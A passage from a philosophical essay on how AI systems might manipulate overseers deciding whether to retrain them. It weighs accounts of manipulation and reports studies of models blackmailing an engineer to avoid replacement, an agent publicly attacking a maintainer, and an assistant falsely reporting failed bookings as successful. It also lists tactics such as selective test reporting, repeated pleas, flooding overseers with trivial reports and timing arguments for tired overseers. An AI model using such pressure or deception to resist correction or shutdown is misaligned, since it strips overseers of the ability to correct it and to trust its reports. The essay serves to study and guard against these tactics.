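This choice is attractive partly because it treats manipulation like lying. A person who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Suppose the system tells Mara that retraining will corrupt customer data. It believes this is false, but because of a bug it doesn't know about, retraining would corrupt the data. The system has still acted manipulatively by the influencer's standard. It is harder to say what it did wrong by an objective standard, since it gave her a true belief, even though Mara would have no reason to trust a system that told her the truth only by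 accident.

The influencer's standard runs into difficulty when the false forecast is sincere. The system believes what it says, so by its own standard it has improved Mara's beliefs and has not manipulated her. That seems right for an isolated factual error, but less so if the system's values are mistaken. Suppose that training has left a system caring too much about uninterrupted service. It thinks Mara should worry more about an outage than about a small chance that the fault will harm a customer, so it describes past outages to her in vivid and accurate detail. By its own standard, it is bringing her worry closer to the right level, so this counts as non-rational counselling. The standard therefore allows the system to press its mistaken values on her as hard as it likes, even though overseers especially need to be able to correct such a system.

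Noggle accepts a similar result for people: a racist who tries to stir up racial fear isn't acting manipulatively if he sincerely thinks his listeners ought to feel it. Werner finds this hard to believe. He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly. On Noggle's account, which uses the influencer's own standard, the principal hasn't manipulated her if he believes that unthinking submission is the proper state for her.

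Werner's most extreme example is Egon, who believes that other people's beliefs and emotions are ideal when they serve Egon. When he influences people for his own ends, he never leads them away from what he considers ideal, so by that standard he never manipulates anyone. The agent in Soares and colleagues' argument, which ranks every outcome by a utility function U, could be an artificial Egon. If it thinks the ideal belief for a programmer is the one that produces the most U, it can lie to prevent a rewrite and still meet its own standard.

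### Repairing the influencer's standard

Dunstan replies to cases like Egon's that the standards are objective and only their application depends on the influencer. An influencer may be wrong about what is true or which emotions fit, but he may not decide that beliefs need only be useful. This rules out the U-maximising agent's excuse. It does not help with the system that overvalues uninterrupted service, because that system applies the standard that worry should fit the situation and is wrong only about how much worry fits.

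Dunstan also answers an example from Jason Hanna, in which a cult leader sincerely believes that his recruiting tactics help people see the truth. One of these tactics is love bombing, which means showering recruits with exaggerated affection. Dunstan replies that a leader who orders his followers to exaggerate their feelings knows he is giving recruits a false impression, even if he believes the doctrine completely. Similarly, a system that sincerely expects retraining to corrupt data would manipulate Mara if it invented a log entry to convince her. It could still describe the outages without manipulating her, because every detail of them is accurate.

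Counting recklessness as manipulation also narrows the excuse. In Dunstan's example, a busy waiter tells a customer that the vegetable soup is vegan without knowing whether it is, and it contains butter. Dunstan counts this as manipulation because the waiter did not care whether he misled her. A system that made its forecast without checking would be reckless in the same way. But a system might check carefully and still get the answer wrong because of the fault Mara is investigating.

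A defender of the influencer's standard could accept the verdict and reply that errors are not manipulation, and that Mara should check important forecasts regardless of who makes them or why. This is a sensible view of the concept, but it means that a ban on manipulation gives overseers little protection from a system that is sincerely wrong about what matters.

### The objective standard

Hanna concludes that the relevant standard is objective, so appealing to his own ideals does not clear the cult leader of manipulation. By that standard, both versions of the false forecast would give Mara a faulty belief, and the appropriate amount of worry would no longer be set by the standards of the system that overvalues service.

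One problem is that honest mistakes would count as manipulation. Dunstan notes that scholars who taught the theory of the four humours in good faith would count as having manipulated their apprentices. To be sure of obeying such a ban, a system would have to keep quiet whenever it might be wrong, and Mara would lose forecasts she needs.

It may also be impossible to apply the objective standard until it is too late, which is the same problem that Renzo's definition has with objective reasons. Retraining the system may be the only way to find out whether retraining would corrupt the data, and whether Mara was too frightened depends on how dangerous the system is.

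Here too, a reviewer can judge the forecast by the evidence the system had at the time. If its records show that the last five rounds of retraining left customer data intact, and nothing relevant has changed, its forecast was unsupported, even if sincere. She can establish this on Thursday, before anyone knows what retraining would do this time. If four of the five rounds had damaged the data, a warning would have been reasonable even if the next round went smoothly.

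It would be odd to call a poor forecaster a manipulator, so this works better as a rule about what a system may tell overseers than as a definition of manipulation. It also cannot settle how much an outage matters compared with harm to a customer, which is a question of values.

For that question, the target's standard may be more useful than Noggle thought. He objected that influencers may not know their target's ideals, but an overseer can write hers down. If Mara's instructions put customer safety ahead of uninterrupted service, the system has a statement of what she considers relevant, and a reviewer can check its influence against that statement. Mara's priorities might be wrong, and the system should be free to tell her so, but it would have to argue against the instructions rather than play on her fear of outages until she stopped following them.

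### Mara's interests and the public's

Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad. In one of her fictional examples, an adviser tells a president that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and the president approves torture and an invasion. The adviser has knowingly made the president excessively self-interested, but in Barnhill's view the adviser has only given information and advice. She cannot simply exempt influence that benefits the target, because she thinks a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine has manipulated him for his own good.

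Her solution, in a 2014 definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that manipulation directly influences someone so that she falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or likely not to be in the present context. Increasing a president's ambition typically promotes his interests, so the adviser does not manipulate him. Giving in to flirtation is typically not in a person's interests, so the nurse does manipulate her patient, even if giving in happens to help in this case.

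This clause causes problems when someone decides on behalf of others. Suppose the system reminds Mara that retraining will delay a launch on which her bonus depends, and she starts to think more about the bonus than about the customers whom a faulty system might harm. She now falls short of the standard for attention, as the system intended. But attending to one's bonus typically serves one's self-interest, and probably does so here, so under Barnhill's definition the system has not manipulated her, even though its influence puts the customers at risk. If the system instead gave her an exaggerated sense of duty, so that she worked all weekend on a fault that threatened the customers, that would count as manipulation, because it is bad for Mara.

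The exaggerated warning may also fall outside the definition, for the same reason. Employers are more likely to blame an overseer for leaving a dangerous system running than for retraining a sound one, so excessive caution may well be in Mara's interest. The definition would then not apply, even though the public could lose a useful system. In Barnhill's own example, too, the president's ambition mostly harms other people.

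One could replace Mara's self-interest with the interests her office exists to protect. A reviewer applying the part of the clause about the present context would then have to know whether retraining this system would be good for the public, which is close to the original question. The part about what is typical works better, because overseers who decide based on their bonuses typically serve the public badly, and a reviewer can know that without knowing whether this system is faulty.

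Dunstan would drop the clause. He points out that an adviser who lies to a president to spur him on has manipulated him, even if the lie helps the president win. Dropping the clause seems simpler for overseers, because Noggle's version already rules out the appeal to Mara's bonus, provided the system thinks the bonus should not influence her.

### Facts, pleas and warnings

The system in the earlier example passed twelve of twenty tests and reports only the passes to Mara. Everything it tells her about those twelve tests is true, but it focuses her attention on the passes when the failures are at least as relevant. If she takes the twelve as a fair sample, she will also underestimate the chance of a fault. This selective reporting therefore counts as manipulation on the trickery account, which doesn't require a false statement or a non-rational technique.

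By the influencer's standard, however, whether the system manipulated Mara depends on what it thought of the eight failures. If it believed a broken test had caused them, it left them out to keep her attention on what mattered. She would still want to know about them and why the system discounted them.

Reporting everything does not solve the problem either. Barnhill, drawing on a tactic Goodin described, gives the example of a politician who overwhelms her audience with acronyms and obscure programmes, then shows them a chart with a single red line pointing down. An AI system could do much the same by giving its overseers four hundred pages of logs and one reassuring graph.

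The plea is harder to judge because nobody knows whether the system has feelings. Sympathy would be appropriate if retraining made things worse for the system from its own point of view. The objective standard may give an answer, but nobody can say what it is. The influencer's standard depends on how much sympathy the system thinks it deserves, and it is unclear whether a system that produces the words "I do not want to be retrained" has any view about that. Someone going by the evidence might allow a little sympathy, in proportion to the chance that the system has feelings, but there is no agreed way to estimate that chance.

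A reviewer can still assess whether a system misdirects its overseer's attention. In one of Noggle's examples, two friends, Hansel and Gretel, take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when he dislikes Gretel's choice. She already knows what he prefers, so he does not deceive her, but his sulking gets her to give his preference more weight than it should have when it is her turn. A system's wishes could be as real as Hansel's and still be no evidence of whether it is faulty. If it states them once and lets Mara judge them, it need not distract her from the fault. If it repeats the plea whenever she opens the logs, pity may distract her from the fault report, and the system would be misusing her attention whether or not it has feelings. Like Renzo's definition, though, the account does not settle how much the wishes themselves should count.

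The exaggerated warning is the clearest of the three. The system gives Mara a false belief about how dangerous it is, and makes her more afraid than she should be. This is trickery even though the fear leads her towards correction. But a system might exaggerate to make her beliefs more accurate. Suppose it puts the risk of serious harm at 5 per cent but knows that Mara halves every risk it reports. It tells her 10 per cent, and she settles on 5. Her estimate of the danger now matches the system's, but she is wrong about what the system's estimate was, and will rely on that mistake when she judges its next report. Dunstan gives the parallel case of a man who gets his friend, a conspiracy theorist, to stop smoking by telling him that nicotine makes people susceptible to government mind control. The smoker makes a better decision, but the man has still manipulated him by deliberately giving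 him a false belief.

### Tactics that the account misses

The threat need not involve any faulty state. Mara may correctly believe that the system will expose her mistake, and be exactly as worried as she should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same difficulty about nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a husband who cooks badly and threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats his food. According to Klenk, the husband is not trying to make her beliefs, emotions or desires fall short of an ideal. A defender of the trickery account might reply that he makes her feel excessively responsible for him, but concern for someone who threatens to hurt himself is hardly excessive.

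The trickery account also misses influence that works by changing a person's circumstances. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes two forms of this situational manipulation. Legislators who attach a "wrecking amendment" to a bill make it so unattractive that its own supporters vote against it. Gerrymandering, which redraws electoral districts to favour one party, changes the result without changing anyone's vote. The full calendar works like the amendment, since Mara is right to think that retraining by Friday has become a worse option. A system could imitate gerrymandering by changing the approval rules so that retraining needs a second signature from someone who is away until Monday. Mara could know about the change and still decide to retrain the system, but she would be unable to do it by Friday. Barnhill sets situational manipulation aside. In her view, the manipulator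 changes the situation so that the response he wants becomes the ideal one, and she says she has no single account of both situational and non-situational manipulation.

The case of the tired overseer is less clear. The system's points are true and relevant, so accepting them may leave Mara with only true beliefs and suitable emotions. Michael Cholbi has suggested that wearing down people's resistance to temptation can lead them to form faulty intentions, which do not reflect their considered values. That could explain why nagging works, but Mara's values may still be sound at eleven at night, when she is just reading less carefully.

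Klenk also questions whether manipulators aim at faulty states at all. A cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils will take more of it wants them to eat well. He may accept that they will choose for poor reasons, but he isn't trying to make them do so. Similarly, a system that wants Mara to leave it alone may be indifferent to whether her beliefs are true. One could reply that anyone who knowingly uses a false belief to get a decision intends the false belief as a means. This covers the false forecast when the system knows it is false, but not the chosen argument, where Mara ends up with a true belief and a good reason for it, or the learned flattery, where the system has no aim concerning her decision.

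## Influence as illegitimate pressure

People who give in to nagging, sulking or blackmail often fully understand their situation, but refusing has become unpleasant or harmful to them. Some philosophers therefore describe manipulation as a kind of pressure, in which the manipulator makes refusing worse for the other person, but not so much worse that it amounts to coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most of these philosophers apply this account only to some manipulation. They think non-coercive pressure is enough to make an influence manipulative, but that a lie that puts no pressure on anyone can be manipulative too.

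Treating manipulation as illegitimate pressure could help overseers, because neither the hidden-influence view nor the trickery account counts a mild threat as manipulation if the system makes it openly and truthfully. But defenders of the pressure view have to explain which pressure is illegitimate, since a good argument also puts pressure on people to accept its conclusion.

### Pressure short of coercion

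In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King discuss a patient whose doctor makes it clear she will be upset if he refuses a drug he needs. He feels intimidated and takes it because he expects to get on better with her if he does, not because he has come to believe it is his best option. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden and colleagues count cases like this, between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

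Joel Feinberg places the ways of getting someone to act on a spectrum of force, running from compulsion through coercion, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. He draws the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting her to act somewhere around manipulation or persuasion.

Good reasons can be harder to resist than bad ones, so ranking influences by strength is not much help to an overseer. If the logs prove that the fault report came from a broken test, Mara can hardly go ahead with retraining because of that report. She could easily ignore a threat to tell her manager about a typing error. Yet only the threat is unacceptable, so something other than its strength must make it so.

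Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) say that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer's primary aim is no longer to convince someone in good faith that an action fits her own rational assessment of the outcomes. Instead, he tries to get her agreement by putting calculated pressure on whichever of her motives he thinks he can exploit. They reserve the word "coercion" for incentives that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist. This explains why showing Mara the logs is not pressure, however little choice they leave her. But the word "primary" is a problem, because a system could send Mara four pages of sincere argument and add one line about her mistake. The system's main aim might well be to convince her, but the extra line would still be a threat.

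### Giving in against one's better judgement

Noggle's Mistake Account covers pressure as well as trickery, because it counts acting against one's better judgement (weakness of will, or akrasia) as a mistake. According to Noggle, manipulative pressure works when and because the target acts this way. Mara might leave the system alone because she dreads the embarrassment it threatens, while still believing that she ought to retrain it. She would have no false beliefs to correct, but she would have made a mistake by her own standards.

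The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, and cites doubts in a 2025 book by Shlomo Cohen. One reason for doubt is that the intimidated patient may be acting on his better judgement. He will need his doctor again, so he may sensibly conclude that keeping her goodwill is worth taking a course of tablets.

The threat can work in the same way. Suppose Mara puts the benefit of retraining at 10 and the harm of the lost time at 6, so retraining is better than doing nothing by 4. The system now threatens an exposure that would do her 5 worth of harm. Retraining is now worse than doing nothing by 1, and if she counts all her reasons, she isn't weak-willed when she leaves the system alone. The system has obtained the decision it wanted by attaching a new harm to retraining, without changing the fault or the work of retraining.

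A defender of the Mistake Account could reply that Mara's judgement as an overseer still favours retraining, and that she goes against that judgement when she protects herself. That is a reasonable claim about someone with a public role, but it relies on a view about which considerations an overseer should set aside. Once we have that view, we can object to the threat without asking about her willpower. The appeal to willpower also makes the verdict depend on her character. If the system made the same threat to an overseer who calmly weighed the consequences and gave in, the account would not count it as manipulation. A reviewer would therefore have to find out what each overseer believed when signing.

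### Reporting a cost and imposing one

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) gives an early definition of manipulation for AI systems. It calls a system's communication manipulative if a person responds in a way that benefits the system because the communication bypassed her rational deliberation, left her in a faulty mental state, or put her under pressure. It describes pressure as "facing a cost from the agent for not doing what the agent says". The definition does not require the system to intend any of this, and Kenton and colleagues admit that it is very broad. For the present question, it suggests that we would do better to look at whether the cost comes from the agent.

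Retraining can have bad consequences, such as taking a service offline for four hours or delaying a launch. A system that tells Mara about these is reporting a consequence. A system imposes a consequence if it will cause it because she corrects the system, for example by revealing a mistake she made. To tell these apart, we can ask what would happen if Mara retrained the system and it took no action in response. The service would still go offline, but nobody would learn of her mistake unless someone else happened to find it.

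This difference matters because a drawback that the system only reports is a reason that bears on the decision. Mara would want to know about the four hours, and she would give them the same weight if a colleague told her. A drawback that the system imposes is no evidence about whether retraining is a good idea, since a system could attach one to any correction, however justified. The system also controls how large the imposed drawback is, so if the fault turned out to be more serious than Mara thought, a system with enough damaging information could threaten to release more of it.

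A reviewer can apply the test without knowing whether the system is faulty. She needs to know what it would have done if Mara had gone ahead, and what it would have done if she had not. That makes it easier to use than Renzo's objective reasons or the objective standard for faulty states. Still, some threats take more work to classify than the one in Mara's case:

- Retraining automatically triggers an audit, which will uncover Mara's mistake, and the system tells her this. It is reporting a cost. It may have a bad motive for bringing the matter up, but she would face the audit whether it spoke or not.
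- The system has a duty to report overseers' mistakes, and says that it will report hers on Thursday whatever she decides. The news may upset her, but she can't avoid the exposure by leaving the system alone, so it gives her no reason to do so.
- The system has known about the mistake since March and mentions its duty to report only when Mara opens the retraining form. If it would go back to saying nothing once she closed the form, it is imposing the cost, even though the duty is real.

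If the system is bluffing and has no evidence of a mistake, it also deceives her. Patricia Greenspan classes manipulation as partly coercion and partly deception because of mixed cases like this.

Offers need the same treatment as threats. Suppose the system offers to finish Mara's overdue report tonight if she leaves its fault uncorrected. The benefit comes from the system, depends on her decision, and gives her no information about the fault. Feinberg places enticement at the gentler end of his spectrum, and most people would not call this offer pressure, but a rule that prohibited only penalties would leave the system free to bribe her. The rule should also cover pressure to correct the system, because a system that refuses to work until Mara retrains it is influencing her in the same way as one that threatens to expose her if she does.

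The test does not cover everything overseers have to worry about. The cases of the selected facts and the tired overseer involve no downside. In the full calendar case, the system creates the downside before Mara decides and can then report it truthfully, so an objection has to be that the system changed her circumstances.

### One plea and six

The plea contains no threat, since the system does not say that anything will happen if Mara refuses. The doctor who tells her patient she will be upset may be making one. She is only reporting her disappointment if she will treat him exactly as before, but she is imposing a penalty if she will be colder or less attentive at his next appointment, and he cannot easily tell which she means. A system could create the same uncertainty if Mara relied on it for her daily work. Kenton and colleagues' examples of manipulative behaviour include a system that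 threatens to stop interacting with someone who won't do what it wants.

If the system makes no such suggestion and will work just as hard for her whatever she decides, it imposes nothing on her by asking once. If retraining would be bad for the system, its plea informs her of a harm that retraining would cause anyway. If the system has no interests that retraining could damage, it has reported a harm that doesn't exist. That is a problem of accuracy, which the trickery account is better suited to address.

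Refusing a plea is unpleasant, and Mara would have been spared this if the system had kept quiet, but the same is true of most bad news. Her discomfort should instead be compared with what she would feel if she learned of the system's preference another way, for instance from a line on the form stating that it prefers not to be retrained. If the plea is harder to refuse only because the system has filled it with begging and reproach, the extra difficulty is pressure.

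Now suppose the plea appears every time Mara opens the retraining form. She opens it six times before Friday, to check a date, add a colleague's name and so on, but she learns something from the plea only the first time. The system does not interrupt her when she opens any other form, so it has added a small, repeated inconvenience to the task of correcting it. Each interruption matters little alone, but together they could lead her to put the form off until she has too little time to complete it.

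Weakness of will is a convincing explanation here. Mara may still believe that she should retrain the system, but close the form because she can't face the plea again. Michael Cholbi's suggestion that manipulators wear down people's resistance also fits this case better than it fitted the tired overseer, since here the system causes the wear. But a reviewer does not need to establish either explanation of Mara's behavior. The reviewer could see from the log how often the plea appeared, what triggered it, and whether it contained anything new.

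The case is less clear if the system repeats the sound argument instead of the plea. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a person who keeps giving rational arguments to someone who has every right to decide for herself and has said she doesn't want to hear them. He is trying too hard to influence her, but he does not seem to be manipulating her. Still, Mara would have much the same complaint about either message. Once she has checked the logs, showing them to her again gives her no further reason to close the form and makes it more tedious to open. A second message would be justified if the evidence had changed, for example because another test had failed since Tuesday. A confirmation box is different because it is the overseers' own safeguard. If they have put one on every irreversible action, it will interrupt Mara whether or not the system favors what she is about to do.

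### Pleas and threats in experiments

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported both kinds of behaviour in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The test resembled the one in which Claude 4 threatened a supervisor over an affair. Here, an engineer took the supervisor's place, and another system was due to replace the model. Testers told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that the replacement was more capable and shared its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values.

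The system card also says that the model strongly prefers ethical means of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to the people who make the decision. The testers removed those means so that it could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. The results therefore do not show whether the model would plead first and turn to threats if the plea failed. To find out, testers would have to let it send a plea, have the engineer reject the plea, and leave the evidence of the affair in the inbox.

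In 2018, before these models existed, Horstmann and colleagues used a robot that objected when people were about to switch it off, and some of them left it on. This suggests that a machine's plea can change what people do. The study is much weaker evidence that pleas lead overseers to make mistakes, because leaving a robot on is a mistake only if there was a good reason to switch it off.

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* extended the blackmail test to 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that read a company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails revealed that Kyle, a new executive, was having an affair, and that the company would replace Alex later that day. In one version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, which the company's new leadership no longer put first. In another, Alex had no assigned goal,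 and the emails said that the replacement had the same priorities. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which each model used blackmail.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
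| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 |

None of the models blackmailed anyone when the company had no plan to replace the model and no conflicting goal, so the threats were a response to the company's intentions. For GPT-4.1, the conflict over goals seems to have mattered far more than the prospect of replacement. Explicitly instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

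Some of the messages presented harm the model would inflict as harm it was only reporting. In a demonstration with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model wrote to Kyle that it had information which could significantly affect "corporate and personal outcomes", without mentioning the affair. It wrote in its reasoning that this wording preserved plausible deniability. In another run, it told Kyle's wife about the affair in what looked like an automatic alert, and falsely claimed that company policy required the notification. A reviewer who went only by the wording might have concluded that the information itself or a company rule would cause the harm, when in both cases the model had chosen to use the information.

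These experiments show that many models were willing to apply pressure. They don't show whether it would have worked, because Kyle was fictional and nobody had to decide whether to give in. The rates also aren't estimates of how often models would do this in ordinary use, because Anthropic had repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave, and had ruled out the alternatives by implying that honest appeals to Kyle had failed and that the board couldn't be reached. The prompts also mentioned the affair and the replacement close together, which may have suggested to the models that they were meant to use the affair to prevent the replacement.

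The models may have recognised a test and played along. To examine this, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation before it acted. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of those where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was in an evaluation. A model's stated reasoning does not always produce its behaviour, so this doesn't settle the matter. But the result is the opposite of what one would expect if the models were making threats only to please their testers.

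According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, meaning that it never resorted to blackmail. In a technical post of the same name, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the earlier threats largely to safety training that consisted mostly of conversations and did not cover tool use. They think the model, faced with an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

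Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined similar temptations. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over three tests, including the one for blackmail. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well.

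A perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't show that a model would refrain from every kind of pressure. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to the test can remove the behaviour it measures and leave related faults in place. They had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, in this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained this way. A model could stop threatening executives but still repeat a plea whenever an overseer opened a form, and the blackmail test wouldn't detect it.

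*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an autonomous agent proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a software library. After a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. The maintainer was not deciding whether to retrain the agent, and one incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is. But it does show that an agent can harm someone after they have made a decision, without warning. Mara could face the same tactic if she approved the retraining on Wednesday and still had until Friday to call it off.

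## Influence that exploits vulnerabilities

A threat to expose a mistake might make an overseer who dreads embarrassment give in at once, but it would not work on one who had already told her manager about the mistake. If the system threatens Mara because it knows she dreads embarrassment, she can complain that it exploited her weakness. Some philosophers include this complaint in their definitions of manipulation, and the European Union has written a version of it into law.

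The idea looks promising when applied to overseers because it could explain what is wrong with influencing someone openly, with true claims and good arguments, when she is in no state to judge them. But it requires a way to distinguish weaknesses from other facts about a person.

### Playing on a supposed weakness

In 1978, Joel Rudinow initially defined attempted manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He then dropped pressure from the list. He argued that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist, and playing on a supposed weakness already covers that case.

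This change keeps ordinary incentives out of the definition. If a supplier tells Mara that prices will double unless her company moves its work to the weekend, he puts pressure on her, but any sensible customer would respond in much the same way. If he shouts at her knowing that shouting makes her panic, he is exploiting a weakness.

The definition also excludes some objectionable threats. Like Noggle's appeal to weakness of will, it does not cover a threat to an overseer who calmly weighs it and gives in, so overseers would still need a separate rule against penalizing them.

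The word "supposed" makes the definition fit corrigibility rather well. If the system believes that Mara is vain and praises her judgement, it has attempted to manipulate her even if she merely finds this funny, and Soares and colleagues' requirement forbids attempts. But the definition doesn't cover the learned flattery, because the system that learned it supposes nothing about her.

Susser and colleagues also require a manipulator to exploit someone's vulnerabilities as a decision-maker, but they add that the influence must be covert. Rudinow does not require this, so he can count Gorin's office worker as a manipulator for openly drinking in front of a recovering alcoholic until she relapses.

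El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, adopt Susser and colleagues' wording but add a distinction between "manipulation", which works through cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, and "exploitation", which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. An overseer could be manipulated when tiredness impairs her judgement, or exploited when she faces a deadline, which would constrain her however well she was thinking.

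### The vulnerabilities in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans several practices, including exploiting vulnerabilities that people have because of their "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. The ban applies only if the exploitation has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or someone else.

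*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) calls for a narrow reading of these bans, on the grounds that violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and attract the highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the distortion must also go beyond "lawful persuasion". A system is likely to stay within lawful persuasion if it operates transparently, facilitates free and informed consent and complies with the relevant laws.

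A tired engineer probably falls outside the ban because her tiredness comes from her working hours, though the answer could change if it were a symptom of a disability. The ban's category of specific economic situations also seems a poor fit for an overseer who fears for her job, though a lawyer might argue that it applies. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI EU Commission Guidance* explains the category by saying that disadvantaged people have fewer resources and lower digital literacy, and gives the example of advertising predatory financial products in low-income areas. Little of this describes someone whose job is to supervise an AI system.

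The harm threshold would exclude many correction decisions as well. Leaving a faulty system in charge of drug doses could do significant harm, but leaving one sorting invoices probably would not. Mara's employer would want to know in either case that the system had waited until she was exhausted.

Article 5 also bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, whatever the victim's age or situation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that this ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. It is therefore more likely to protect overseers, and it could cover the learned flattery. It is much less clear whether sending a true message at a bad hour counts as a manipulative technique.

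### Five weaknesses of an overseer

A healthy, well-paid overseer of working age still has weaknesses that an AI system could exploit. The evidence for these weaknesses comes mostly from customers, volunteers and simulated users, so it only suggests what might happen to overseers.

Fatigue is the most familiar vulnerability. Michael Cholbi's account of nagging relies on ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Large replication studies have since found the effect to be small or absent, so the theory is weak support for the idea that fatigue makes people easier to manipulate. Applying that idea to overseers requires only the more modest claim that people read less carefully when they are exhausted. Few would dispute this, although how much less carefully will vary from person to person.

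Deadlines leave less time for checking. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) describes a study in which 120 people received neutral or manipulative replies from a language model. Some of the replies used emotional urgency, a claim to authority or an appeal to what other people do, and the changes in behaviour lasted beyond the first conversation. The urgency in those replies came from the wording, but Mara's Friday deadline is real, and a system could use it simply by raising a complicated objection on Thursday afternoon.

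People also defer to machine advice. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If one person in five would have chosen badly anyway, a fivefold rise in the odds means that more than half would now do so. The result doesn't separate deference from the effect of clever arguments, but the ratings suggest that participants did not notice the advice was bad.

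Attachment can build up over months of working together. In a study by Horstmann and colleagues, some people left a robot switched on after it objected to being switched off, even though they had only just met it. When the assistants tested by Jiang and colleagues used a customer's loneliness to push a product, they most often presented themselves as someone she could rely on. This is evidence of what assistants try, but little evidence of how often it works.

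Lastly, an overseer often depends on an AI system for information about that system. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a booking assistant whose simulated users could not see whether a booking had gone through. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the assistant learned to tell them that failed bookings had succeeded. Sharper users would have been no more able to detect this at the time. Mara is in the same position whenever the system summarises its own test results and she has no other way to see them.

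### A sound argument at eleven at night

Under Rudinow's definition, the case of the tired overseer, where only the timing is suspect, counts as attempted manipulation because the system assumes that Mara is weak late at night and relies on it. If she had slept all afternoon and read the message with full attention, the attempt would have failed, but it would still have been an attempt to manipulate her.

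Unlike the bypass view's verdict, this verdict does not depend on whether tiredness affected her reading. It also stays the same if the system discloses why it is writing so late, because the system is still relying on her exhaustion.

A system can use knowledge of a weakness without exploiting it. If it notices that Mara is tired, it could shorten its message, put the most serious problem first, or suggest that she decide in the morning. Each of these makes her tiredness matter less to the decision. Manipulation depends on her tiredness affecting the decision, since otherwise the system would have no reason to prefer that she decide at eleven at night rather than ten in the morning.

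A reviewer can check the record for signs that a system timed its argument to reach an overseer who was tired. If the system finished the argument at 2 p.m. and held it until 11 p.m., although it normally sends reports as soon as they are ready, the delay needs an explanation. A late message would be unsurprising if an overnight test had just finished or the system had just discovered that customers were losing data. Timestamps don't prove why the system waited, but they are easier to obtain than a reliable account of what it was trying to do.

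The system's timing differs from ordinary tact because Mara has to judge whether its argument is any good, and it has picked the hour when she is least able to do so. Few people would object to an employee waiting until her manager is cheerful before asking for a day off, but the manager doesn't have to detect a fault in the employee to answer.

### When any trait can be a lever

A system that predicts Mara well can use her virtues, such as conscientiousness, as well as weaknesses such as tiredness. Suppose she never signs a retraining form until she has read every open problem report. On Thursday the system files forty reports of real but trivial defects, such as misaligned columns and slow-loading pages, and reading them all takes her past Friday. She was wide awake and everything she read was true, but the system used her conscientiousness to delay its own correction.

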